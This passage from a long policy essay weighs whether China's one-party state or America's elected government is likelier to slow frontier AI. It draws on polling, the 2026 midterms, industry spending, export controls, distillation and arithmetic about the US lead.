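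The campaign may have badly damaged investment in Chinese start-ups. According to The Diplomat, which seems to rely on figures from the *Financial Times*, the number of new Chinese start-ups fell from more than 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024. Yuan-denominated venture capital funds raised $125 billion in 2017 and $5.38 billion in 2024. The campaign cannot explain the whole decline, because fundraising peaked three years before officials stopped the Ant sale. The pandemic, a property crisis and American restrictions on investment also contributed. But investors who had seen the government stop one of the world's largest share sales had good reason to be more cautious about Chinese technology.

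The campaign shows that the Party can severely punish companies, including ones run by very rich and well-known people, but it is poor evidence that the Party would use this power to make AI safer. The main cases concerned finance, monopoly, data security and private education, and officials intervened after the companies had become large. The pressure also eased as the economy weakened and the government became friendlier to technology companies. In February 2025, Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders.

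Officials can also intervene in how an AI laboratory is run. The authorities in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's managers and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. A government that can do this could probably stop a training run too. But these controls protect DeepSeek's secrets and help it keep its staff, a sign of how much the government wants the company to succeed.

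Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, challenges the third premise more broadly. He argues that AI agents are becoming a form of power that no legal system can hold to account, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies, just as they cannot stop the wind from carrying pollution across their borders. This is persuasive for AI systems that already operate across many countries, but much less so for a model still in training, which depends on a known company, a building full of chips and a large supply of electricity. A state that controls all of these can act before the model spreads. Still, a party that holds back its own companies would remain exposed to AI built abroad, as it is to foreign pollution, and this weakens the case for restraint.

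### Subsidies and selective enforcement

In ordinary times, Chinese officials influence AI companies mostly by less dramatic means. Cheng and Lim examined corporate constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents and cases such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. They found that the state typically holds minority stakes in private AI companies and has influence through board seats and special shares, but the founders often run the business. The central government sets broad goals. Local governments offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants to encourage companies to pursue these goals, and they enforce rules selectively. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that they rely on public information, so they may have missed pressure that officials apply in private.

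The local subsidy programmes that Cheng and Lim describe support research, development and investment, though subsidies could in principle also pay for safety work. Provinces and cities have competed since 2017 to become centres of AI. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, plans to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) by 2027. Its officials gain by showing that they can deliver what the national leadership wants, and a laboratory that delays a product for more tests does not help them meet that target.

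This weakens the argument's assumption that a ruling party has a single aim. Xi may worry about losing control of AI, while a mayor worries about missing a growth target. If Xi clearly ordered companies to stop training a model, local officials would probably obey, since the consequences of refusing would be severe. But vague advice to balance development with security leaves them free to favour the industry they have paid to attract.

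Zhang argues that similar incentives shape enforcement. China and the United Arab Emirates have laws on privacy and intellectual property, she writes, but the national goal of promoting AI often takes precedence, "resulting in lax enforcement". The Chinese state is a supplier, customer and investor in the AI industry as well as its regulator, so strict enforcement can hurt its own interests.

Zhang's examples mainly concern data and copyright, so they do not show that officials are equally relaxed about chatbot tests. China delayed public chatbots in 2023 while it finished its rules, despite the commercial cost. This contrast fits selectorate theory fairly well, because overlooking breaches of copyright or privacy mostly hurts authors and patients, whereas a chatbot that departs from the Party's political line is a problem for the Party itself.

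Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) also helps explain why long lenient periods can end suddenly. She argues that Chinese regulation of technology companies moves between lax and harsh phases because power is concentrated at the top. Lower officials hesitate to act against a favoured industry until the leadership signals that it wants action, and then they compete to show zeal. The leadership eventually eases off because of the damage this causes. If AI follows this pattern, companies may face few limits for years and then very strict ones, possibly after an accident that earlier limits might have prevented.

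### Growth as a reason not to slow down

Without an electoral mandate, the Chinese Communist Party depends heavily on performance legitimacy, the acceptance a government earns by delivering growth and order. The first premise can therefore support the opposite conclusion. If a weak economy endangers the Party and AI promises to strengthen the economy, a party intent on survival should want more AI. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled an analysis of the 2023 chatbot rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in Party circles.

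The government has turned this idea into AI Plus, a national programme that aims to bring AI into every industry. It grew out of Internet Plus, an earlier campaign that did the same with online services. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment described AI Plus as a rallying cry without a detailed plan. That August the State Council set numerical goals, including a penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

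State-owned companies and local governments had already begun using DeepSeek's models in their work, despite billions of dollars of debt. Doctors used DeepSeek to help plan treatment, and officials used it to help search for missing people. Xi told the Shanghai conference in 2026 that the core industries of the "smart economy" were worth at least one trillion yuan, about $140 billion. In the same speech, he compared AI to a horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

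Officials who favor growth also have a say in the rules. During the economic slump after 2022, the Party gave the NDRC, the economic planning agency, more influence over AI policy. The agency promoted a procedure in which officials assess how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence. A proposal to slow AI would have to pass that assessment, and officials could estimate its economic costs much more easily than the chance that it would prevent a disaster.

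The Party can promote wider use of tested AI in hospitals and factories through AI Plus while taking great care over frontier models. Companies would still have plenty to install if frontier development slowed. But the programme gives millions of officials and managers a reason to want better AI soon. It also means a later halt would do more economic damage, because many more businesses would depend on the technology by then.

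### Why control has tightened and loosened since 2017

The Party has not steadily tightened control as AI became more powerful, which is what one would expect if fear for its survival were the main influence on its AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment divides the record into four periods and explains them by how strong the economy was and how advanced Chinese leaders thought their country's AI had become. The leadership tightened control when both looked good and let companies grow when China seemed weak.

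| Period | Economic growth | How leaders saw China's AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5 percent a year | Still catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3 percent in 2020, 8.4 percent in 2021 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | First algorithm rules, campaign against technology companies |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1 percent in 2022, 5.4 percent in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softened chatbot rule, AI law postponed |
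| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Weak economy | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Labelling rule, AI Plus, closer supervision of DeepSeek |

The first period began with a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's share of global investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, more than the American share. At the time, leaders thought of AI mainly as separate tools, such as facial recognition. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party concluded that stricter rules would not hold the industry back.

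The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, during a property crisis and just as protests broke out against the Zero COVID lockdowns. This period is the hardest to explain with the survival argument. Chatbots had just made it easier to produce text that censors would not like, and the public was unusually restless, yet the government softened its draft rule within months. It still issued a binding rule with political tests.

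The Carnegie Endowment offers two explanations, and perceived technological position fits the dates better than economic growth. Growth was steady from 2017 to 2019, when there were few rules, and officials stopped the Ant share sale in 2020, the weakest year for growth in the table. Beliefs about technological position match all three completed periods, but three is a very small number, and other causes overlap with them. For instance, Xi was running a campaign against inequality during the crackdown, and the Party wanted firm political control around its hundredth anniversary in 2021.

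The two explanations imply different policies for the period since 2025, because Chinese AI has looked strong while the economy has not. In that time the government has both added rules and promoted AI. Lu's reading supports the technological explanation. She writes that officials treated the safety of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products run) as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and began to emphasise it as those models approached the frontier. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected Xi's 2026 speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on which models companies may publish.

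Neither prediction involves deliberately limiting the pace of AI development, and prominent Chinese advisers reject that approach. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026 that development comes first and that fears alone do not justify limits that hold it back, the South China Morning Post reported. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the pace to depend on evidence and markets, according to a TASS summary of the newspaper's report. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not prevented innovation.

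Gao would make an exception for systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits of their design. Researchers who worry about loss of control fear those systems most, so his view is less dismissive than it first sounds. But developers may not discover that a model has such abilities until they have trained it, so a rule that applies only once the abilities are proven could come too late.

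## Why an elected government might restrain AI, and why it might not

Elected politicians have a reason to restrain AI that Chinese officials lack, because voters who think it is moving too fast can remove them. Most Americans think it is, but few vote mainly on AI, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a safety law for AI developers. The binding rules on frontier models come from state governments, despite the president's attempts to override state AI laws.

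The argument that democracies restrain AI is that voters want it restrained and politicians who ignore them lose office. If the president still refuses to act, the argument goes, courts, state governments, members of Congress, journalists and the companies' own employees can act without him. Selectorate theory offers some support, because a leader who needs millions of supporters can win them more cheaply by protecting everyone than by paying off each one.

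The argument holds only if the worries people express in polls affect how they vote and the politicians they elect can pass a law. Both conditions are doubtful in the United States.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said AI was developing too quickly.

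In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

These answers show a broad wish for restraint, but respondents rated each priority separately, so nobody had to say how much growth they would give up for safety. Someone who fears losing a trucking job and someone who fears a model escaping human control can both answer "too quickly" while wanting very different laws. The heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown at the time, which may have raised the numbers.

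Republicans sound less worried than Democrats when asked about the dangers of AI. In a September poll, 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 53 percent of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Republicans then held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so the governing party was under less pressure from its own supporters to restrain AI.

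### Public opinion in China and other autocracies

In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. This result doesn't show whether Chinese people want their government to slow AI down, because a person can like chatbots and still want strict rules for them.

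Kiss and Rosa-García similarly found, across 47 countries, that the more democratic a country was, the less its people accepted and trusted AI. They compared each country's score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index with its average answers in an online survey of 48,340 adults, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025. Respondents said how far they accepted the use of AI, whether they expected it to be accurate and safe, and whether they would rely on its output.

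A country five points higher on the index scored about 0.7 points lower on acceptance, on a seven-point scale, before any adjustment. Five points is a little less than the distance between China and the United States. The difference shrank to about 0.2 points after Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for age, sex, education, income and knowledge of AI. The adjusted link was still statistically significant for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, but not for trust.

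The adjusted figure may be too low. If authoritarian governments promote AI and train people to use it, adjusting for knowledge of AI removes part of the effect of regime type. The unadjusted figure is probably too high, because democracies tend to be richer and older. The pattern held when the authors dropped China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. They suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions by officials may object less to opaque decisions by software, but they did not test this. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

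A more basic worry is that people in authoritarian states may not answer surveys honestly. The political scientists Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg tested this in China in a 2019 article, *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*. They gave some respondents a list of harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Others got the same list plus one sensitive statement about the government. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual revealing an opinion on it. Direct questions produced about 25 percentage points more support for the regime than this method did.

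Answering a question about AI is less dangerous than answering one about the Party, so the bias should be smaller, though the Party's enthusiasm for AI may discourage some criticism. Even if the bias were just as large, Ipsos's Chinese figure would fall only to about 58 percent, still well above the American one. Fear also cannot easily explain the results of a European study that Kiss and Rosa-García cite. Among its 4,004 respondents in eight countries, those in "flawed" democracies viewed AI more positively than those in full democracies.

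Sampling is another problem. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, and such people may expect to gain more from AI. Censorship can also shape honest answers by limiting what people read. The survey is probably right about the direction of the difference between the two countries, but its estimate of the size is less reliable.

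Public wariness of AI has not clearly led to stricter laws. Among the eleven countries compared earlier, only one of the six democracies had a binding general AI law. Using the 47-country survey, Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in democracies are more sceptical of AI. The survey also asked about regulation, but they analysed only acceptance and trust, so their results do not show whether people in democracies demand more rules.

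### Whether Americans vote on AI

How much AI appears to matter to voters depends on how pollsters ask. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts to choose a single issue. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict voters' top three issues. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) surveyed 5,062 adults and let them express concern about every issue. The AP Voter Poll surveyed roughly 100,000 people who voted in November's midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). NBC's exit poll asked how much data centres, which house the computers that run AI, had affected people's votes, according to Nazzaro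 and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

| Question | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which issue should be Congress's top priority? (Navigator Research) | May 2026 | 1% chose AI |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (Punchbowl News) | April 2026 | 6% of staff included AI or data centres |
| How concerned are you about AI's role in the economy? (Pew Research Center) | September–October 2026 | 50% very concerned; 74% for petrol and energy prices |
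| How important was AI to your vote? (AP Voter Poll) | November 2026 | About 25% "crucial" |
| How important were data centres to your vote? (NBC) | November 2026 | 23% "crucial", another 33% "major" |

The 1 percent and the 56 percent can both be accurate, because many people care about AI but almost nobody cares about it most. About nine in ten voters in the AP poll called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. Attention to AI may also have grown between May and November, but the questions differed, so it is impossible to tell by how much.

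In the midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, and took six governorships from Republicans, the president's party, according to Lau and colleagues. Several winners had campaigned against data centres. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures to restrict them, and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that they sided with the industry in only one.

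Much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills, land and the lack of local jobs, rather than the risks of AI. A town that blocks a data centre to keep its power cheap may slow AI without meaning to make it safer, and the company may build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that 21 of the successful measures were in one state, Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

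It is unclear whether politicians lost because they ignored the public on AI. Prices were rising, the war with Iran had pushed up energy costs, and voters blamed Trump for much of this. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced a halt to new data centre permits, but he still lost to a Democrat who called the halt a pause "in name only". His reversal is better evidence than his defeat that elections can restrain AI, because it shows a politician changing policy when he feared the voters.

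### What the industry's money bought

In August 2025, investors and executives tried to make politicians afraid to support stricter AI rules by launching Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network claims to have raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, a rival network with ties to Anthropic, backed candidates who favour stricter rules.

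The two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to a count HR NEWS cites from The Intercept. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. If the two counts are comparable, the other network, which wanted stricter rules, spent nearly as much, so the industry's money went to both sides.

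Leading the Future put about $8 million into a campaign against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores had done roughly what most Americans tell pollsters they want, but he lost his primary for Congress in June. One primary is weak evidence, but legislators elsewhere could conclude that sponsoring such a law might hurt their own campaigns.

The networks' spending was less successful in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and that most of the Republicans they backed lost. In South Carolina, two committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Individual donors gave far more. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Texas Republicans, according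 to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), though he had many aims besides AI.

Lobbying may achieve more than campaign money because voters rarely notice it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, though none had shipped.

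### The votes a federal law would need

Winning Congress is not enough for the Democrats to pass an AI law. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so they must persuade at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House.

Some subjects can attract that many votes. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that is also meant to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters see their electricity bills every month. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon has no comparable group of voters behind it, and people don't notice the benefits when it works.

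Members of Congress also disagree on what a safety law should contain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to let companies stop their own systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

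House members disagree even about which committee should handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI bills, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor.

### Who acted when the president would not

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI, mainly because he fears China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. On 29 September, the day after the poll's interviews ended, he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Its main measures are voluntary, such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety, but it leaves room for later regulation.

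A government might choose an accord of this kind if it wanted to calm the public without slowing the industry. This one required little of the president, and no official can fine a company simply for abandoning it. It could still have some effect, because audits create records that Congress might later demand. A company that falsely told the public it had passed an audit might also face a claim under consumer law.

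States have done more, because they can pass binding laws without the president's consent. Republicans have also joined the effort. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill to make AI companies disclose their safety protocols and any incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to try again, Keith reports. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, which should make further laws easier to pass there.

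Congress can investigate even when it cannot pass a law. Senators questioned Huang in public on 3 December, and Democrats have promised many more inquiries once they take over in January, including some into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. An inquiry can uncover facts and embarrass a company, but it cannot force the company to delay a model.

The Federal Trade Commission can burden leading AI companies more directly by investigating them. But it is a poor example of a body that acts independently of the president, because he dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025. In July, it also voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on the policy statement that would displace conflicting state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

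The press had a faster effect with Nvidia. On 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had identified a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, as a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. On 7 November it reported that the Commerce Department had approved chip buyers with links to blacklisted companies. Within the next sixteen days, the department closed a loophole on renting chips abroad and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. A Republican committee chairman released the licensing records. Officials may have already planned some of this, but the timing suggests that the reports made them act sooner. However, these measures restrained a rival country's AI and did not make American models safer.

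Private lawsuits can restrain companies directly. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. That October the company announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It was also facing other lawsuits and pressure from politicians, so the decision cannot be attributed to this case alone. Such lawsuits need a victim and a provable injury, so they are a weak defence against a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

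Courts are generally better at stopping a government than at making it regulate. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled many of Trump's tariffs illegal, but no court could order him to write an AI safety rule that no statute requires. Colorado's retreat from its AI law before any judge had ruled on it suggests that litigation can also weaken restraints on AI.

Employees have the least formal power but some of the best information. In 2026 workers at AI companies made their case about the pace of AI development in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is not binding, so its effect depends on whether managers, reporters and legislators respond. Still, the freedom to write one matters, because employees of DeepSeek, in China, would take a much greater risk by publicly criticising their company's pace.

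### Why restraint is easy to reverse and hard to abolish

Restraint that depends on one elected official can end when that official leaves, as Biden's executive order on AI did. Laws last longer, but a new majority can repeal them. The industry is preparing for that possibility, and Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign. A company that expects weaker rules in two years has less reason to invest in meeting strict ones now.

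But elections can also restore restraint, and because power is divided, one government is unlikely to remove all of it. A new federal rule needs the House, the Senate and normally the president to agree. If each had an even chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the rule would pass one time in eight. Some state rule, however, survives if even one state holds out. If ten states each had an even, independent chance of keeping their laws, at least one would do so more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the true odds are less extreme, but some state rule is still more likely to survive than a new federal rule is to pass.

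One large state's rules can affect what companies do elsewhere. When a company publishes a safety framework because California requires it, people everywhere can read it, and the company may find it cheaper to follow one set of procedures than fifty. A state has less influence elsewhere through rules that a company can satisfy in that state alone, such as a limit on where it builds data centres.

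If China's Party leaders dropped pre-launch tests to speed up growth, no province could keep the tests in force, and no opposition party could campaign to bring them back.

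## Whether a country's place in the AI race explains its caution better

A country's place in the AI race can explain policy changes that its type of government cannot. Under the same ruling party, Chinese officials softened their draft chatbot rule after ChatGPT made them think they had fallen behind, then began to stress the safety of advanced models once Chinese developers had nearly caught up. A lead lets a country slow down with less risk of falling behind, but the US government has not used its lead to do so.

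The rival explanation is that a country's caution depends on its place in the AI race, not on whether its government is elected. A country well ahead of its competitors can slow down without losing its place, but a close follower that slows down risks falling further behind. A country short of advanced chips will develop AI slowly whether or not its leaders are cautious. If this is right, China and the United States would each act much as they do now even if they swapped political systems.

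### Slowness that nobody chose

Chinese laboratories trail partly because they lack computing power. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed the shortage to American export controls and limited capital. The shortage slows Chinese AI, but a laboratory that cannot get the chips for a larger model is not holding back out of caution.

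One way to tell whether a laboratory is cautious or just short of chips is to see what it does when it gets more of them. A cautious laboratory might decide against training a larger model, or use the extra computing power for safety tests, while one that had only lacked chips would train the larger model.

Chinese officials show no sign of welcoming the delay. The November 2026 US rule on renting chips abroad requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry called such limits an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, United Daily News reported.

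China does seem to be passing up some chips it could buy. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can get under licence, but US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few because China wants to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, China is accepting slower AI development to help its chip industry, not out of caution about AI.

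Financial pressure can also make a company's pace a poor guide to how dangerous its managers think AI is. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that a company may postpone training when it can't afford the computing, but release products faster when investors want growth.

The United States can also lift its export controls on chips. Trump has suggested that it could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China has no binding limit on frontier training that would restrain its developers if the chip shortage ended.

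### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so the real gap may be larger. To account for this, a writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to Epoch's figure, as a personal estimate.

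Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap. According to NDTV, it judged leading Chinese open-weight models comparable to closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap at 6 percent in July 2026, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. But we can't tell from a percentage on a set of tests how long one country could slow down before the other caught up.

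That also depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated this in three steps, which ChinaTalk summarises:

1. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
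3. Distillation from stronger American models recovers about 6.5 of those months.

This leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's seven. A 16-fold computing advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead if all doublings count equally. An eightfold advantage would imply a lead of just under ten months, and a 32-fold advantage just over sixteen. Even miscounting the chips by a factor of two would change the estimated lead by only about three months.

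Other assumptions could matter more. IFP's method assumes that the past link between computing power and capability will continue, and that both countries use their chips about equally well. ChinaTalk accepts the second assumption because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and are at least as likely as those with fewer to find ways of saving computing power. Companies also use chips to serve customers, so the ratio for training alone may not be 16.

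The evidence on distillation is limited. IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1 model, and copying a rival's model from outside may work less well.

The estimates also don't fully agree, so "about half" is a rough figure. If the real gap is nine months, either distillation recovers only four of the 13 months, or the lead without it would be more than 13. ChinaTalk's writer suspects that Chinese laboratories gain more than 6.5 months from following. With a nine-month gap, that would make the lead without any following more than 15.5 months, which is longer than the computing advantage predicts.

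### How Chinese laboratories learn from American ones

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that developers often distil models legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own. The dispute is about copying a rival's model without permission. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found about 16 million exchanges used to copy its models in this way, and attributed roughly 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax. In September it described a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba. Much of this copying targeted programming, a skill that could help AI systems build their successors.

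American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But it expects them to find ways around the safeguards, and resellers in China already offer access to its models through foreign proxies. Customers can also still see much of what a model does, such as the code it writes.

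China would still depend on American laboratories without distillation, because its own laboratories learn from them in other ways too. Chinese laboratories can buy specialised training data more cheaply once American ones have had it for a few months. Knowing that a result is possible is sometimes enough for a laboratory to reproduce it. Researchers also change jobs, talk to one another and piece together methods from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

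### A year at half speed

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and its laboratories run at half speed for a year. They would make six months' worth of progress. If China keeps its normal pace, it would make twelve, and the American lead would shrink from seven months to one. If both continued at those speeds, China would catch up after fourteen months.

If half of China's progress depends on American advances and slows with them, China would make nine months' worth of progress in the year instead of twelve, and the American lead would shrink only to four months. China would need 28 months to catch up.

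The remaining lead is L − T × (1 − v) × (1 − d), where L is the lead at the start, T is the number of months, v is American speed as a share of normal, and d is the share of China's progress that depends on the United States. The table uses the lowest British estimate, Epoch's average and the ChinaTalk writer's higher figure.

| Lead at the start | After a year, China's pace unchanged | After a year, half of China's progress dependent |
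|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China ahead by 2 | US ahead by 1 |
| 7 months | US ahead by 1 | US ahead by 4 |
| 9 months | US ahead by 3 | US ahead by 6 |

The dependent share of one half is only an illustration. IFP estimated how much of the American lead distillation closes, not how much China would slow down without new American models to learn from, but its figures lead to a similar result. Without distillation, a 13-month lead would shrink to seven months after the year at half speed. If distillation then closed half of the remaining gap, the lead would be 3.5 months. If it still closed a full 6.5 months, the lead would be only two weeks, though Chinese laboratories should gain less from American models as the gap narrows.

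A complete halt would be much riskier. If the United States made no progress for a year and China kept its current pace, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month deficit. If half of China's progress depended on American advances, the United States would still be one month ahead.

Most proposals are milder than a halt, and some limit computing power instead of speed. IFP estimates that halving American laboratories' computing power would eventually set them back only about 3.25 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

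It also considers requiring American companies to test new models for an extra six months before release. Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the balance between the countries might hardly change. But American companies would keep improving their most capable models internally, so the delay would do little about a loss of control that began inside those companies.

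The arithmetic supports ChinaTalk's view that the United States could regulate without an agreement with China, at least for about a year. That view has less support for a longer slowdown, which would give China time to make more of its own chips.

### How large a lead is large enough

The American lead is central to Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slow down more, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room".

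This argument depends on China keeping its pace even if the United States slows down. If half of China's progress depended on American advances, the United States could give up 14 months of progress, twice what Amodei's rule allows, before losing a seven-month lead.

It also depends on a Chinese lead being dangerous in itself. Anthropic has argued that democracies have to lead to shape the rules and norms for AI, and it says export controls have helped protect their advantage in computing power. The company would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors had fewer chips and could not copy its models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

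Qian replies that no lead ever seems large enough. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but when she asked how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle to slowing down is anxiety about China more than any measured gap. When tests show China is behind, people point to its engineers, electricity or data instead.

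She finds these worries exaggerated. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks.

Some of the anxiety is reasonable, because estimates of the gap range from four to nine months, and in the example a slowdown that is safe with a nine-month lead could erase a four-month one. A government could allow for this uncertainty by naming the lead it wants to keep and ending the slowdown when the lead shrinks to that size. If it doesn't name a number, politicians can use a lead of any size as a reason to race.

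American leaders speak for an elected government, but they already argue from the country's place in the AI race. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI would make the United States lose its lead over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead.

### Pacing as containment

Chinese state media describe American calls to slow down as a way to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected several such views for the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

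The Chinese foreign ministry was less specific. Asked about the calls to slow down, spokesman Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance. Zhao takes this as an objection to how Amodei framed his proposal, not a position on any particular way of slowing development.

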